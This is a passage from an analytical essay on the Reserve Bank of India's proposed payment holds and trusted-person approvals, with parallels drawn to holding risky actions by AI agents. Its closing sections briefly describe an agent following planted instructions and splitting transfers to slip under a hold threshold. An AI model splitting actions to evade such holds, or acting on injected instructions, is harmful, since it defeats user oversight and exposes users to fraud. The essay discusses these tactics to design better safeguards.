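RBI also doesn't estimate what share of all transfers the rule would hold, so nobody can work out how many honest payers would wait for each fraud the rule covers. But readers can use the paper's figures to calculate how many holds would be too many.

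Suppose victims' cancellations save 10% of the money at risk, and an hour's wait costs the average payer ₹10. Both numbers are invented. By the earlier rule for when a hold is worthwhile, delaying every transfer above ₹50,000 would be justified if it caused fewer than 2.1 billion holds a year. Lowering the threshold to ₹10,000 would be worthwhile only if it added fewer than about 150 million holds, and removing the threshold only if it added fewer than 34 million.

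Each reduction in the threshold therefore protects less additional money than the last, but probably delays more people, because small payments are usually more common than large ones. The best threshold is the point at which lowering it further would burden customers more than the extra money protected is worth. Banks could find that point more easily than RBI's readers because they know how many transfers of each size their customers make.

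### Objections from banks

Comments closed on 8 May 2026. NDTV Profit's *Bankers Oppose RBI's 1-Hour Lag On Online Transfers Over Rs 10,000* overstates the opposition in its headline. The bankers it quotes accepted a one-hour delay but wanted the threshold raised to at least ₹25,000, with exemptions for taxes and emergencies. One worried that the delay could slow the growth of the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant payments by phone.

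Under the table's assumptions, a ₹25,000 threshold would still cover between 92% and 98.5% of the money lost. Granting the bankers' request would therefore reduce coverage by at most 6.5 percentage points. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how many transfers fall between ₹10,000 and ₹25,000, and that number isn't in the published comments.

Other bankers had practical objections. In The Telegraph's *Speed-safety tightrope*, an executive at a private bank says the delay "cannot be universal" and gives the example of a customer buying a mobile phone for more than ₹10,000. But RBI exempted merchant payments, so that customer would not normally have had to wait. The example better fits someone buying a second-hand phone from a stranger, and that buyer might welcome a pause, though the seller might not.

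The same executive makes a stronger point about the cost to banks, which would have to build queues for pending transfers, let customers cancel them and change how they settle payments with one another. The Payments Council of India has estimated that UPI needs nearly ₹100 billion of investment a year. Banks and payment companies already bear much of that, and banks aren't allowed to charge merchants for UPI payments. The break-even figures above leave out the cost of building the delay system. Adding a queue to one agent's harness should be much simpler than changing a national payment system.

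An industry source in Business Standard's *Banks okay with RBI's payment delay proposal, seek easing of ₹10,000 cap* asks what would happen if scammers moved to merchant payments, which the delay doesn't cover. A senior banker quoted in the same article, who supported the delay, says "there is no scientific method to determine" the threshold. He thought RBI could only try a number and see what happened.

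Banks could test the delay much as Intercom tested its chatbot, by assigning customers at random to no delay, a ₹10,000 threshold or a ₹25,000 threshold, then comparing fraud losses, cancellations and complaints. This would be far more reliable than watching the national total after a launch. Reported losses tripled between 2023 and 2024, then rose by less than 1% in 2025. If the delay had begun in January 2025, RBI might easily have credited it with the slowdown, which happened without it.

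### What RBI proposed instead

RBI's draft rules, published on 23 November 2026, leave out the one-hour delay (Panda, 2026, *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*). *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also reports that RBI dropped it. Neither article gives a reason. The decision shows that RBI preferred other measures, but it isn't evidence that a delay would have failed, since nobody tried one.

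RBI's new draft in effect replaces the enforced delay with an approval prompt that expires. A customer may name a trusted person, who has one hour to approve any transfer above a limit the customer chooses. If the trusted person refuses or doesn't answer, the bank rejects the transfer. Under the April proposal, a transfer would have gone ahead after an hour unless the payer cancelled it.

This protects better against a victim who doesn't realise anything is wrong, because the person deciding hasn't been talking to the scammer. It also costs more when the trusted person is asleep or on a plane. One banker told The Telegraph about a similar problem with the April version of this measure, in which a parent has to pay a hospital while the son or daughter who should approve the payment is unavailable. (A hospital that takes merchant payments would be exempt.)

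The replacement also reaches fewer people. In April, RBI wanted to require trusted-person approval for customers aged 70 or over and people with disabilities unless they opted out. In the November draft, it is voluntary for everyone and doesn't cover UPI transfers, according to Panda. A scammer could therefore avoid the approval by asking the victim to pay by UPI.

Under the draft, customers would still have to wait 24 hours before a trusted person's role begins, and another 24 hours before they can replace that person, raise the limit or leave the scheme. Banks would also cap the total a customer can send in the first 24 hours after switching on a payment channel. These waits apply to rare changes to the safeguards, so they barely affect everyday payments, but they stop a scammer from getting a victim to remove the protection during a call.

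Designers of agents could copy this by letting users switch off holds on risky actions but making the change take effect the next day. Usage data from Claude Code suggest that many people bypass a safeguard that slows them down. With the delay, anyone who switches off the holds out of annoyance or haste would still be protected during the current task, and users who dislike the holds would only have to wait once.

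RBI also wants banks to provide a "stop switch" that immediately blocks all outgoing payments started by the customer. The switch is useful only after someone suspects fraud, and it can't retrieve money already sent. None of these measures is in force. Comments on the draft close on 14 December 2026, and Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the planned start.

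### Holds triggered by suspicion or by an earlier event

Other countries choose which payments to delay in different ways. The table follows RBI's summary of their rules.

| Country | What triggers the delay | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| India, April proposal | A non-exempt transfer above ₹10,000 | 1 hour |
| United Kingdom | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty | Up to 72 hours |
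| Singapore | A high-risk step, such as activating digital banking on a new device, resetting login details or first paying a new payee | At least 12 hours |
| Sweden | Each bank decides, within a package agreed in 2024 | Each bank decides |

A British bank has to judge each payment, so its rule resembles the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode more than a fixed label. The bank can hold a suspicious payment of any size and leave a large but ordinary one alone, but it needs good evidence, since a scam that looks normal will go through. It must tell the payer about the delay and explain it. It may also use the time to contact the recipient's bank or the police, so the protection doesn't depend entirely on the payer noticing the scam.

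Holding one payment for the British limit of three days causes as much waiting as holding 72 payments for the Indian hour. A hold that long makes sense only if the bank is accurate in choosing which payments to delay. Even one wrong choice could be expensive for an honest customer who is buying a car that afternoon.

Under Singapore's rule, the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments from an account during the 12 hours after a high-risk step. Like Waghmare and Sufi's session-aware rule for agents, it treats a normally harmless transfer as suspicious because of what came before it.

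RBI's summary includes no figures on how many payments these countries delay, how much fraud the delays prevent or how many customers complain. It is evidence of what regulators and banks consider acceptable, but not of which trigger works best.

Discussion in India has also moved toward delaying transfers that look suspicious. The Reserve Bank of India asked in April whether the delay should depend on how risky the payer's bank considers a transfer. It is also working on a platform that would give banks a risk score for each transaction before they carry it out. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has pressed banks to identify and temporarily suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behaviour. Banks could combine a risk score with a minimum amount, so that they hold only large transfers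 that also look unusual.

### Scams that outlast or avoid the hold

In a "digital arrest" scam, criminals pose as officials and keep a victim under pressure for hours or days. Moneylife doubts that a one-hour delay would help, because the victim may still be on the phone with the criminals when it ends. Business Standard reports over 21,900 complaints about these scams between January and August 2026, involving more than ₹6.47 billion, or about ₹295,000 per complaint.

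At that pace, digital arrests would account for roughly 4% of a year's losses, if total losses stayed at the 2025 level. A one-hour hold could therefore be nearly useless against them and still help overall. Any other scams that keep a victim convinced overnight would increase the share of losses that the hold is unlikely to prevent, but RBI doesn't break down its figures by how long the deception lasted.

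Scammers can also have a victim split a payment to stay below the threshold, for example by sending ₹50,000 in six transfers of about ₹8,300. The bank could detect this by adding up everything a customer sends to the same account in a day, although the scammer might then supply six accounts. Moneylife notes that RBI's planned risk platform could look for such patterns. Splitting also takes more work and gives the victim more chances to become suspicious, so a threshold may deter some fraud even when scammers know how to avoid it.

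### Where agents differ from bank customers

The comparison with agents works best for actions that are rare, final and able to cause large losses. Large transfers have all three properties, and a few of them account for most of the possible loss. The same pattern made holding two calls out of 200 worthwhile in the earlier example. RBI's fraud figures, which cover millions of reports, support this pattern for payments, but it is still an assumption for agents because the available incident collections don't record losses in a way that allows the same calculation.

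A payment also has a set amount, so the bank can compare ₹40,000 with a ₹10,000 threshold without understanding why the customer is paying. Most tool calls have no such amount, so a value threshold works directly only for purchases, refunds and similar actions. Payments by agents are at an early stage in India, where the operator of UPI has put its protocol for AI on hold while it builds safeguards, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026).

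Under RBI's April proposal, the person who could cancel a payment was usually the one the scammer had deceived. When an agent follows planted instructions, its user may know nothing about them and can judge the action without having been deceived. In this respect, a hold should protect an agent's user better than a bank customer. But the customer at least knows about the payment, having just made it, while the user may not know that the agent is about to act. A hold on an agent therefore needs a notification more than a hold on a payment does.

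An attacker who controls an agent's instructions has a reason to split a payment to avoid a threshold, while an agent that makes an honest mistake does not. The agent can make six transfers, or 600, without getting tired or suspicious, so adding up related actions is more important for agents than for people.

Agents also act much more often than bank customers. Suppose a customer makes four transfers above the threshold each month. An agent that makes 200 calls every ten minutes makes 1,200 an hour. If the harness holds 0.8% of them, its user gets about ten holds an hour, or as many in 25 minutes as the bank customer gets in a month. People who would accept an hour's wait for an occasional large payment might still refuse a much shorter one every six minutes.
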